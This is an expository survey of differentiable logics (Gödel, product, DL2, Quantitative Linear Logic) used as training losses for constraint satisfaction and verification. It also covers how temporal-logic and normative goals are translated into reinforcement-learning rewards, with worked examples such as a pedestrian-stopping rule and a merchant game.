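Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, set out the usual objective. Take a training example with input x̂ and label ŷ, a network f, and a specification φ whose numerical value is ⟦φ⟧. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

L(f(x̂), ŷ) + λ · max ⟦φ⟧(f(x), ŷ), with x ranging over all inputs near x̂.

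L is the ordinary prediction loss, and "near" means that no input value differs from the original by more than a chosen distance ε. For images with brightness between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 allows each pixel to become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. The second term is the highest logical loss at any nearby input, multiplied by a weight λ.

Finding the exact maximum at every training step would take too long, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. It repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the logical loss, and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the input the search found.

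The logic also has to produce a loss that varies across inputs that satisfy the constraint, because the search often starts at one of these and has to move towards an input that violates it. If the loss is flat wherever the constraint holds, the search has no direction to follow and can miss a nearby violation.

The weight λ also matters, because different logics produce numbers of very different sizes. Flinkow and colleagues recalculate it during training so that the weighted logical gradient is half as long as the gradient of the prediction loss. With a fixed λ, a comparison between logics would partly measure which one produces larger numbers.

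### Connectives as arithmetic

The table defines the connectives of four logics. Here a and b are the values of two formulas, and p is a positive number that the engineer chooses.

| Logic | Fully true | Fully false | a and b | a or b | not a | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 | 0 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a | max(1 − a, b) |
| Product | 1 | 0 | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a | 1 − a + ab |
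| DL2 | 0 | ∞ | a + b | ab | none | none |
| QLL | −∞ | +∞ | (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) | −a | b − a |

Gödel and product logic are fuzzy logics, developed for statements without sharp boundaries, such as "this person is tall". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies how these logics behave as training losses. Training has to raise the fuzzy truth value, so the loss is the negative of that value. The implications in the table come from reading "if a then b" as "not a, or b". Fuzzy logicians also use a second kind of implication, which is fully true whenever a is no truer than b.

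DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), introduced in 2019, builds its formulas from comparisons between numbers. It translates "u is at most v" into the loss max(u − v, 0), which is zero if the comparison holds and otherwise equals the amount by which u exceeds v. DL2 adds losses to express "and", because the sum is zero only if both are zero, and multiplies them to express "or", because the product is zero if either is zero. It has no operation for "not", so the engineer has to rewrite "it is not the case that u is at most v" as "u is greater than v" before translating it.

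Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) assigns each constraint a real number, which can be positive or negative. A negative value means the constraint holds with some margin, and a positive value means it is violated. QLL interprets "and" as log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. As the parameter p grows, "and" approaches the exact maximum and "or" approaches the exact minimum.

A value of 0 means completely false in Gödel logic, completely true in DL2 and exactly on the boundary between true and false in QLL. An engineer who moves a formula from one of these logics to another without adjusting the sign can therefore train a network to break the constraint. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) put several fuzzy logics and DL2 into one framework in the proof language Rocq. They had to reverse DL2's scale to make the comparison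 consistent, and they also found and fixed errors in the published literature.

### How an "and" divides the gradient

Suppose that, for images with a pedestrian, the specification requires the network's output for "stop" to be at least 0.9 and its output for "accelerate" to be at most 0.1. On one such image, the network outputs 0.2 for "stop" and 0.3 for "accelerate", so it misses the first requirement by 0.7 and the second by 0.2. The next table shows the loss for the conjunction and its slope with respect to each part.

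| Operation for "and" | Loss | Slope for the 0.7 breach | Slope for the 0.2 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum (DL2) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 1 (QLL) | 1.17 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 5 (QLL) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

For p = 1, the calculation is log(e^0.7 + e^0.2) = log(2.01 + 1.22) ≈ 1.17, and the first slope is 2.01 / 3.24 ≈ 0.62.

The maximum corresponds to Gödel logic, where a conjunction is only as true as its least true part. It sends no gradient to the smaller breach, so training ignores "accelerate" until the output for "stop" has almost caught up. With a hundred requirements, only one would receive a gradient. The sum weights both parts equally however much they differ, so training can accept a larger breach of one requirement in exchange for a slightly bigger improvement in others. Log-sum-exp gives more of the gradient to the larger breach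 but still gives some to the smaller one, and p controls how uneven the split is.

Product logic multiplies the truth values of the two parts, here 0.3 and 0.8, to get 0.24. The slope for each part equals the value of the other, so the worse part gets the larger slope, 0.8 against 0.3. But if both parts have a truth value of 0.1, both slopes are only 0.1, so the network learns least when both parts are far from true. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that taking the logarithm removes this problem, because the slope for a part with value a becomes 1/a. The loss is then the same as cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

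The maximum can also prevent training from finding a solution. Van Krieken and colleagues give the formula "(a or b) and (not a, or c)", starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Under Gödel logic, the gradient raises a until it passes 0.5, then lowers it again. Neither b nor c ever moves, although setting a and c to 1 would satisfy the formula completely. From random starting points, gradient ascent found a complete solution in 88.8 per cent of cases.

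### Why no "and" has every desirable property

Engineers would like an "and" to have at least three properties:

- It is *idempotent* if combining a value with itself changes nothing, so that stating a requirement twice has no effect.
- It is *associative* if grouping makes no difference, so that "(a and b) and c" has the same value as "a and (b and c)".
- It is *shadow-lifting* if, when all parts have the same non-zero value, improving any one of them improves the whole. The name refers to parts that otherwise stay in the shadow of the worst one.

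No operation for combining scores can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) gave the argument in a remark, and later papers cite it as a theorem. Suppose three requirements have scores of 1, 1 and 1.1, where higher is better. If the operation is idempotent and associative, we can merge the two equal scores, which leaves 1 and 1.1. Scores of 1, 1.1 and 1.1 reduce to the same pair, so both sets must receive the same overall score. But the second set differs from the first only in that one score has risen from 1 to 1.1, and a shadow-lifting operation must give a higher overall score for such an improvement if it is small enough.

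Every logic therefore lacks at least one of these properties. The maximum is idempotent and associative but not shadow-lifting. The sum and log-sum-exp are associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent. An ordinary average is idempotent and shadow-lifting but not associative. For example, averaging 0.8 with the average of 0.4 and 0 gives 0.5, while averaging 0.8 and 0.4 first and then averaging the result with 0 gives 0.3.

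Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their "and" for signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measurements should behave over time. They designed it to take a weighted average in which the worst part counts most, and to approach the worst part's value as the others become very good. Together, these properties mean that improving one part can lower the combined score. With the setting they used in their tests, parts scoring −1 and −0.7 combine to about −0.93, while −1 and 0 combine to about −0.97.

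In their test, a simulated robot had to keep returning to two regions within set times. They ran 25 trials for each operation at each level of guidance. With some initial guidance, both the ordinary minimum and the new operation found a feasible solution every time, and the new one was 20 to 25 per cent faster. Without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, the new operation in 60 per cent, and an older shadow-lifting operation based on means in 48 per cent. Shadow-lifting helps a learner detect partial progress, but in this test it didn't guarantee progress towards the right solution.

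### "If there is a pedestrian, stop"

Most rules are implications, and a network can satisfy an implication in two ways. For example, a network that breaks the rule "if you detect a pedestrian, stop" can learn either to stop or not to detect the pedestrian, and logic alone does not favour either correction.

Suppose a network gives "there is a pedestrian" a score of a = 0.6 and "the car should stop" a score of b = 0.3. In product logic, the implication a → b has the value 1 − a + ab = 1 − 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.58. Its slope is b − 1 = −0.7 with respect to a and a = 0.6 with respect to b. Training therefore lowers the pedestrian score slightly faster than it raises the stopping score.

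The imbalance grows as training continues. If the two beliefs can move freely and the steps are small, a² − (1 − b)² stays constant. It starts at 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, so a reaches 0 when b is about 0.64. The rule is then completely true, and the network's belief that someone is in the road is zero. If a had started at 0.8, b would have reached 1 with a at about 0.39. In a real network the two beliefs share weights and the prediction loss also changes them, so the outcome is less clear-cut, but the logical loss still acts to lower a faster than it raises b whenever a is smaller than 1 − b.

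Van Krieken and colleagues analyse the same problem with the rule that all ravens are black. Most things in the world are neither ravens nor black, so when a network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black, the object probably isn't a raven. Training should therefore usually lower the network's belief that it is one. They measured the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network using labels for only 1 per cent of the images and rules for the rest, such as "if two images both show a 3, they show the same digit". With product logic, only 8 per cent of the gradient went to the "then" part of the rules.

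About 99 per cent of the gradient on the "if" parts pointed in the right direction, but guessing would achieve about the same rate, since two random images rarely both show a 3. Accuracy still rose from 95.2 per cent without rules to 96.5 per cent with them. A pedestrian detector could produce a similarly high average. Most frames contain no pedestrian, so lowering the belief that one is present is usually right, but it is wrong in the frames the rule exists for.

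Other fuzzy implications divide the gradient differently without solving the problem. The Gödel version in the table, max(1 − a, b), takes the larger of 0.4 and 0.3 in the driving example, so it changes only a, the belief in the pedestrian. The second kind of Gödel implication, which is fully true when a is at most b and otherwise equals b, never changes a. When a = 0.1 and b = 0, it pushes at full strength towards stopping, even though the network's belief in a pedestrian is low. QLL's b − a always pushes equally on a and b.

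Van Krieken and colleagues propose passing the implication's value through an S-shaped curve, which weakens the gradient for rules that already hold and for those that are completely false, so thousands of easy cases don't dominate training. However, the curve multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so in the driving example their ratio stays at 7 to 6. A more direct remedy is to take the "if" part from a human label instead of the network's prediction. The label is fixed, so the whole gradient acts on the "stop" output. Flinkow and colleagues write their constraints this way, with the true class of each image as the condition. Where no labels exist, someone has to check after training that the network's "pedestrian" output still corresponds to pedestrians.

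### What a low loss means

A loss is adequate if it is low when the specification is satisfied, and only then. DL2's loss is provably zero exactly when the constraint holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that this guarantee has little bearing on real training, where the loss never reaches exactly zero.

Two networks can have the same average loss but breach a constraint in very different ways. Suppose the mean breach over a hundred test inputs is 0.01. One network may miss the requirement by 0.01 on every input, so it never strictly satisfies the constraint, though the breaches may be too small to matter. Another may satisfy the constraint on 99 inputs and miss it by 1 on the last. The second network is more dangerous if that last input shows a person pushing a bicycle at night.

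QLL has an exact guarantee of the same kind, but only for the hard version of the logic, which uses a true maximum and minimum. In that version, a formula holds exactly when its value is zero or less. The smooth version used in training shifts this boundary. If two requirements both hold with a margin of 0.1, each has the value −0.1, but with p = 1 their conjunction has the value −0.1 + log 2 ≈ 0.59, which wrongly indicates a violation. If two alternatives both fail by 0.1, their disjunction has the value 0.1 − log 2 ≈ −0.59, which wrongly indicates that it holds. A negative smooth loss still proves that every part of a specification holds if the specification is built only from "and", because log-sum-exp is never smaller than the maximum, but it doesn't prove that a specification containing "or" holds. The shift can reach (log n)/p for n parts. For two parts with p = 10, it is at most 0.07,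 so both examples get the right sign.

Capucci and colleagues try to give every value of the loss a meaning, including those far from zero. In ordinary logic a statement either has a proof or doesn't. In QLL each proof has a number, its validity. A proof starts from the network's outputs at one particular input x, where an output with value v contributes e^(−v), and each rule of inference combines the numbers of the steps before it. The provability of a formula is the highest validity that its proofs reach or approach. The theorem states that, for every p,

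e^(−⟦φ⟧) = the provability of φ, given the network's outputs at x and the label.

For example, the breaches of 0.7 and 0.2 have values e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.50 and e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. With p = 1, the rule for "and" adds the reciprocals of these values and inverts the sum, giving 1 / (2.01 + 1.22) ≈ 0.31. The loss computed earlier was 1.17, and e^(−1.17) is also about 0.31.

This is possible because QLL builds on linear logic, in which using an assumption twice takes more resources than using it once. Repeating a requirement therefore changes the value, so the failure of idempotence is part of the logic rather than an error in the arithmetic. Whenever training lowers the loss at x, the formula becomes more provable at x.

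The result is weaker than the word "adequacy" suggests, because Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which the network satisfies φ as e^(−⟦φ⟧). The link between loss and satisfaction therefore holds by definition, and the mathematical content is the equality with provability. A degree of 0.31 is neither the probability that the rule holds nor the share of inputs on which it holds, and the degree exceeds 1 when the loss is negative.

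The theorem also covers only propositional specifications, which have no "for all" over an infinite range. A robustness constraint must hold for every image within ε of a given one, and there are infinitely many such images. Capucci and colleagues leave that quantifier outside the logic and use a search for the worst nearby input instead. The theorem then applies at the input the search finds, but a worse one may exist. The average over training examples is also outside the logic, so the problem of the hundred inputs remains. Capucci and colleagues plan to extend the logic with quantifiers. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the loss after training to satisfaction of the original constraint.

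### How often trained networks pass verification

Without such a bound, the evidence that one loss works better than another comes from experiments. In May 2026 Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with QLL, DL2, the Varnai–Dimarogonas operation and, for some constraints, four fuzzy logics. They stated the constraints in the specification language Vehicle and then ran the verifier Marabou on a random sample of test images. They gave Marabou 30 seconds per image to check whether the constraint held for all inputs within ε of that image.

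The constraints were:

- *Class robustness*: the output for the correct class stays the highest.
- *Clothing and footwear*: on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes, the output for the correct class stays above those of all classes in the other group. The network may confuse a coat with a shirt but not with a sandal.
- *Threshold*: the output for the correct class stays above a fixed number.
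- *Dice*: for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.

The table gives the percentage of images for which the verifier proved the constraint, with the standard deviation over five training runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Constraint | QLL | DL2 | Varnai–Dimarogonas | No logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class robustness, MNIST | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0 | 0 |
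| Class robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 23.2 ± 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothing and footwear | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Threshold, MNIST | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Dice | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 6.2 ± 6.2 |

All the fuzzy logics scored 0 on class robustness. Flinkow and colleagues used the second kind of implication for them, whose gradient is zero when a is no larger than b. Van Krieken and colleagues had found that this kind mostly failed to improve on training without rules, so a different implication might have scored higher.

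The spread across seeds is large. DL2's five runs had a mean of 10.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 21.6, so one run must have reached nearly 50 per cent while the other four stayed close to zero. An engineer who trained a single network could have concluded that DL2 works about as well as QLL or that it doesn't work at all. On the dice, with only 68 test images, QLL's lead over the Varnai–Dimarogonas operation is well within the spread. The clothing result is the most convincing, because the gap is several times larger than the variation. That result used p = 1, and with p = 5 the figure was 87.2 ± 12.3. QLL also reduced accuracy somewhat. Its networks classified 84.4 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 86.9 per cent for DL2 and 87.4 per cent without any logic.

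The threshold constraint helps explain the advantage. It contains no "and" or "or", so QLL and the Varnai–Dimarogonas operation produce exactly the same loss and results. DL2 differs only in replacing negative values with zero. Its loss goes flat once the output passes the threshold, so the search for nearby violations has no gradient to follow and the loss does not push the output further to build up a margin. Because of this difference, DL2 reaches 24 per cent and the other two reach 93 per cent. Flinkow and colleagues say they cannot yet separate this effect from that of the smooth connectives on the other constraints.

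The class robustness result has a simpler explanation. QLL compares the output for the correct class with every output and combines the comparisons with log-sum-exp. With p = 1, this gives exactly the cross-entropy loss. With the p = 5 used in the experiment, it gives one-fifth of the cross-entropy loss on outputs multiplied by five. Minimising this loss at the worst nearby input is therefore very close to adversarial training, a standard method for making classifiers robust that involves no logic. The networks in the "no logic" column had no adversarial training, so the 46 per cent doesn't show that QLL improves on the standard method. The clothing constraint is a better test because it has no equivalent standard method.

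The experiments also show that testing by attack can be misleading. Such a test runs the same kind of search as training and counts the images for which it finds no violation. Each row below gives the average result for one logic and constraint.

| Training | Passed attack with own loss | Passed attack with QLL loss | Verified | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, class robustness, MNIST | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
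| DL2, clothing and footwear | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| QLL, class robustness, MNIST | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| QLL (p = 1), clothing and footwear | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |

The same Gödel networks appear to do very well when the attack uses the Gödel loss and fail almost completely when it uses QLL's. The Gödel loss gave the first attack little to guide its search, so the attack found few violations. The same weakness had also made the training less effective. Testers should therefore build the attack from a different loss than the one used in training, and treat the result as an upper limit on how often the constraint holds.

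Even the stronger attack does not settle every case. For the DL2 networks trained on clothing and footwear, the verifier could neither prove nor refute the constraint for more than a third of the images. Some of those images may satisfy it, so 31.0 per cent is a lower limit on the share that do. Settling such cases takes a lot of computing time. On a single machine, training all the networks took about three days and 17 hours, and verification took almost nine days. Flinkow and colleagues had deliberately kept the networks tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels.

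## Turning a goal over time into a reward

A loss built from logic scores a network's output for one input at a time. Many requirements, such as "reach the destination without ever using the bus lane", concern a whole sequence of events, so no single output satisfies or breaks them. Engineers usually use reinforcement learning for such goals. They have to state the goal in a logic that can express time, then find rewards whose best policies are also best for the goal.

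### Goals as statements about whole runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run, an infinite sequence of situations in each of which every atom is true or false. It adds four operators to the connectives of propositional logic:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always", from "globally"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually", from "finally"): φ holds now or at some later step.
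- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Let b stand for "the car is in the bus lane", d for "the car is at its destination" and p for "the car is at a petrol station". The safety goal "never use the bus lane" is G ¬b, and the reachability goal "get to the destination" is F d. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, written (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p). This formula requires p to be false until a step where it is true, and false at every step after that. A car that never visits a petrol station violates the formula, because U ("until") requires the visit to happen at some point.

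A finite recording can show that a car has broken a safety goal, such as staying out of the bus lane forever, but it can't prove that the car will never break it. For a reachability goal, a recording can prove that the car has arrived, but not that it never will. If the goal is to visit the petrol station exactly once, a recording with one visit neither proves nor refutes it, because the car may return. Training only produces finite recordings, which causes problems later.

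In an environment with chance events, the same policy can produce different runs, so the usual score for a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

### A duty with a fallback

Suppose the written requirement is "never enter the bus lane; if you do enter it, leave at the next step". The obvious translation is

G ¬b ∧ G (b → X ¬b).

The second half adds nothing. In a run that satisfies the first half, b is never true, so the second half holds automatically and the whole formula is equivalent to G ¬b. Suppose an obstacle forces two cars into the bus lane, and one leaves after a single step while the other stays for an hour. Both violate the first half, and therefore the whole formula, whatever they do next. An agent trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula has no reason to leave. If the obstacle is unavoidable, every policy scores zero, so all policies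 are equally optimal. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni showed in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the primary duty makes the fallback redundant in this way. Dropping the first half doesn't help, because G (b → X ¬b) alone is satisfied by a car that swerves into the bus lane every other step.

Logicians call such fallbacks contrary-to-duty obligations, and they are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives Article 20 of the Act as an example. A company that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

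In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, Oφ means that φ ought to be the case. Oφ can be true while φ is false, so a breach doesn't contradict the rule. "φ is forbidden" is written O¬φ, and "φ is permitted" is usually written ¬O¬φ. The bus-lane requirement becomes O¬b and an obligation to leave that applies if b is true.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that LTL might be unsuitable for real-life rules because it lacks this distinction. His example is a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law:

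1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Rule 2 excuses collecting the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

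His LTL version gives the opposite result. Let A stand for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information. The translation expresses "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. If permission is the absence of a prohibition, "A is permitted" is ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A, "A will happen". The ban in rule 3 becomes G ¬A → G ¬D. Because the organisation did collect personal information, G ¬A is false, so the implication is true and the ban on medical information no longer applies. The run satisfies all the formulas, so a checker would report that the organisation complied.

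Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL, since "permitted" does not mean "will happen". With C for a court order and B for destroying the personal information, they sort all runs into three groups:

| Group | Formula (slightly simplified) |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D) |
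| Violating | F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

Every run belongs to exactly one group, and the organisation's run is a violation because D occurs without C. Governatori had already conceded that his paradox refutes one formalisation and not LTL itself. He still objects that somebody must work out which runs the law allows before writing formulas like these, so all the legal reasoning happens outside the logic. This means extra work when training an agent but doesn't prevent it, since a person can do the reasoning once, though they will have to redo it whenever the rules gain an exception. Switching to deontic logic may not avoid the paradox, since Governatori notes that it also arises in the standard version of that logic.

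The dispute also revealed two details to check in any fallback. The first is whether the fact or the breach triggers it. If collecting information were enough to trigger the duty to destroy it, an organisation with a court order would have to destroy its evidence. The second is the deadline, which F B does not set, so an agent can postpone the destruction forever without breaking the rule at any particular moment. Alechina and colleagues point out that a real rule would set a time limit.

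The bus-lane requirement can be graded in the same way. G ¬b describes full compliance, F b ∧ G (b → X ¬b) describes runs in which the car enters the lane but always leaves at once, and F (b ∧ X b) describes the rest. These formulas do not rank the second group above the third, so that ranking must be specified separately, which can be done with rewards.

### Rewarding compliance or penalising breaches

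One way to keep the ranking is to use a deontic logic to supervise the training, as in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). These methods must run a complex reasoning program each time the agent reaches a new state. The restraining bolt, a technique that needs less computation, attaches a separate reward to each temporal formula and adds these to the agent's ordinary reward. It uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, and compiles each formula into a small automaton that tracks whether the run so far satisfies it.

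Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that rewarding compliance can backfire. In their game, a merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to a market, and a rule forbids cutting trees. The restraining bolt adds r points at every step when the merchant isn't breaking the rule. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ = 0.9, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

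On one small map, cutting a tree brings 50 points at once and another 100 at the market six steps later. Together these are worth 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1 points, so r has to exceed 103.1 to make obedience worthwhile. But the merchant also collects r points for each step it lingers among bandits, and finishing the journey beats lingering only if r is below about 60.0. No value of r satisfies both limits. As in the bus lane, the cause is that a conditional rule holds whenever its condition is false, so the merchant earns points for obeying the tree rule even where there are no trees.

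Neufeld and colleagues give no reward for compliance and subtract points for each breach, with a separate penalty for each rule. In one test, the merchant should stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, hand over its goods instead of fighting. The penalty is 5 points for each entry and 120 for each failure to surrender, so the merchant still has a reason to surrender after breaking the first rule. When the game forced the merchant through a dangerous area, it surrendered its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. The method works only if the program resets the automaton after every breach. "The merchant eventually enters a dangerous area" stays true once it is true, so without a reset the second entry would have brought no further penalty.

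The researchers had found these penalties by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, had the designer rank the rules and let an algorithm compute the smallest sufficient penalties. For the two rules about bandits, these were 2.9 and 67.7. In another task, the merchant also had to reach the market before sunset, and this rule had priority over the ban on entering dangerous areas. Without the sunset rule, the merchant obeyed the ban by circling near its home until time ran out, like the car that obeys the driving rule by never moving. With the sunset rule, the penalty for entering a dangerous area was 57.5. The right penalty thus depends on the environment and the other rules as well as on the rule itself. The calculation for this second task took about two and a half hours, on a small grid.

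The method guarantees the lowest discounted count of breaches, in order of priority, so later breaches count for less. At γ = 0.9, two breaches ten steps from now count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, less than one breach now. A policy that is best by this count can therefore break a rule more often than necessary.

A fallback duty also needs its own test, because an agent that rarely breaks the primary rule gives few chances to observe what it does afterwards. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) forced a simulated agent to make the wrong move, then checked whether the fallback duty held from the resulting state.

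### When a reward preserves the goal

Once a formula states the goal correctly, the next question is whether some reward has the same best policies. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Designers normally know the states, the actions, and which atoms are true in each state. They don't know the probabilities, so the agent has to learn them by trial and error.

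*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a translation as a procedure that takes the formula φ and everything about the environment except its transition probabilities P, and returns a reward. The translation is optimality-preserving if, for every choice of P, each policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the probability of satisfying φ. Because the translation may not depend on P, one reward has to work for all environments with the same states and actions. Some policies that are optimal for φ may not maximise the reward, which is harmless. The definition does not cover policies that are good but not optimal.

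There are two common ways to combine rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The long-run average is the limit of (r₀ + … + r₍ₜ₋₁₎)/t as t grows.

### Exactly one visit to the petrol station

The petrol-station example has two states, the road and the station. On the road, the car can wait or drive to the station. From the station, it returns to the road. An ordinary reward function assigns a number to each transition regardless of what happened earlier.

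No such function expresses "visit exactly once". Let w be the reward for one step of waiting. A car that visits once and then waits forever has a long-run average of w, because the few steps spent on the visit don't affect that average. A car that waits forever without visiting also averages w, so the two policies tie whatever the rewards are. If the first is among the best, so is the second, which is certain to fail the goal. With a reward of 100 points per visit, the car shuttles back and forth forever and averages 50 points per step. Discounting doesn't solve the problem either, because after its visit the car is in the same state as before, with the same rewards ahead, so if waiting forever is best then, it was already best at the start.

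The reward lacks a memory. A reward machine supplies one by combining the reward function with a small automaton, whose state changes as events occur. Three states are enough here:

| Machine state | Visits so far | Reward per step | Next state after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | none | 0 | u₁ |
| u₁ | one | 1 | u₂ |
| u₂ | two or more | 0 | u₂ |

A car that never visits stays in u₀, and its average reward is 0. If it visits exactly once, it stays in u₁ from then on and its long-run average is 1. If it visits again, it ends up in u₂, and its long-run average is 0 because it earned points only for the limited time between the two visits. When events are random, the expected average equals the probability of visiting exactly once.

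The agent's input must include the machine's state as well as the car's position, because the right action on the road depends on whether the car has already refuelled. Engineers therefore train the agent on the six combinations of two positions and three machine states. The machine also has to keep running after training. If a restart sets it back to u₀, the car will refuel again.

### Why discounting can prefer the worse route

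Most reinforcement learning uses discounted rewards, and a natural reward for F d is 1 point on arrival. Suppose one route reaches the destination in a single step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while another always reaches it after 20 steps. The second route is better for the goal because it is certain to succeed. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 for the risky route and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 for the safe one, so the trained agent takes the risky route. The safe route has the higher expected reward only if γ¹⁹ is greater than 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.9945.

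With a higher discount factor, the same problem arises on longer routes. At γ = 0.999, the risky route has the higher discounted value once the safe one takes 107 steps or more. Designers could allow for this if they knew how long routes take, but that can depend on the unknown probabilities. Suppose the 20 steps are replaced by a queue from which the car gets through with probability q at each step. If q is above zero, the car eventually gets through with probability 1, and the discounted value is qγ / (1 − (1 − q)γ). At γ = 0.99, this is 0.98 for q = 0.5, which is higher than the risky route's value, but only 0.50 for q = 0.01, which is lower. The states and actions are the same in both cases, so the translation has to give both the same reward and the same γ.

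Alur and colleagues prove that no reward avoids this problem, even one that depends on the entire history. Suppose the queue never moves. The direct route must then score higher by some margin. Now suppose the queue moves, but so rarely that the car will almost certainly still be waiting after a thousand steps. Discounting makes everything after those steps count for almost nothing, so the scores hardly change and the direct route still scores higher. But a car that joins the queue is now certain to reach the destination eventually, so the direct route is the worse option if it has any chance of failure.

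Several published methods guarantee the right result if the discount factor is high enough. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so nobody can compute it in advance. Engineers instead choose a high default without knowing whether it is high enough.

### A translation that works for every LTL goal

Long-run average reward does not discount the future. Alur and colleagues give reward machines for safety and reachability whose average reward equals the probability of satisfying the goal. But they also show that a machine that only observes which atoms are true cannot handle G F p, "visit the station again and again". Such a machine must give a higher average reward to constant visits than to none. A run with very rare visits then gets almost the same average reward as a run with none, although it satisfies the goal. As a result, a policy that visits constantly with probability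 0.999, and otherwise never, gets a higher average reward than one that visits rarely but is certain to keep returning.

They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for every LTL goal. The construction first turns the formula into an automaton and tracks the automaton's state together with the environment's. It then finds regions of these combined states in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying the goal. Giving the agent 1 point for each step inside such a region does not ensure that it satisfies the goal. On the petrol-station map, the road and the station together form such a region for G F p, so a car that waits on the road forever would collect every point without ever refuelling.

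The machine therefore also fixes one action for each state in the region, for example "on the road, drive to the station". If the agent takes any other action, the machine permanently stops giving reward, so an agent can average 1 only by following a plan that satisfies the goal. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred. Whenever a new one occurs, it recomputes the regions and lets the agent start over. This can make the machine exponentially large. If the designer knows the possible transitions but not their probabilities, the machine needs essentially no more states than the automaton for the formula.

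The proof uses two facts. First, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the goal. Second, for every policy that satisfies the goal with probability p, some policy, possibly the same one, has an average reward of at least p. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum probability of satisfying the goal, and any policy whose average reward is within ε of that maximum also satisfies the goal with a probability within ε of it.

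### What training can guarantee

Training seldom finds an exactly optimal policy, so it matters whether policies that are close enough to optimal for the new objective are also close to optimal for the original one. Alur and colleagues call a translation with this property robust. They prove that no robust translation exists from safety goals to discounted rewards. This holds even if the translation can also modify the environment, as long as each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the real one.

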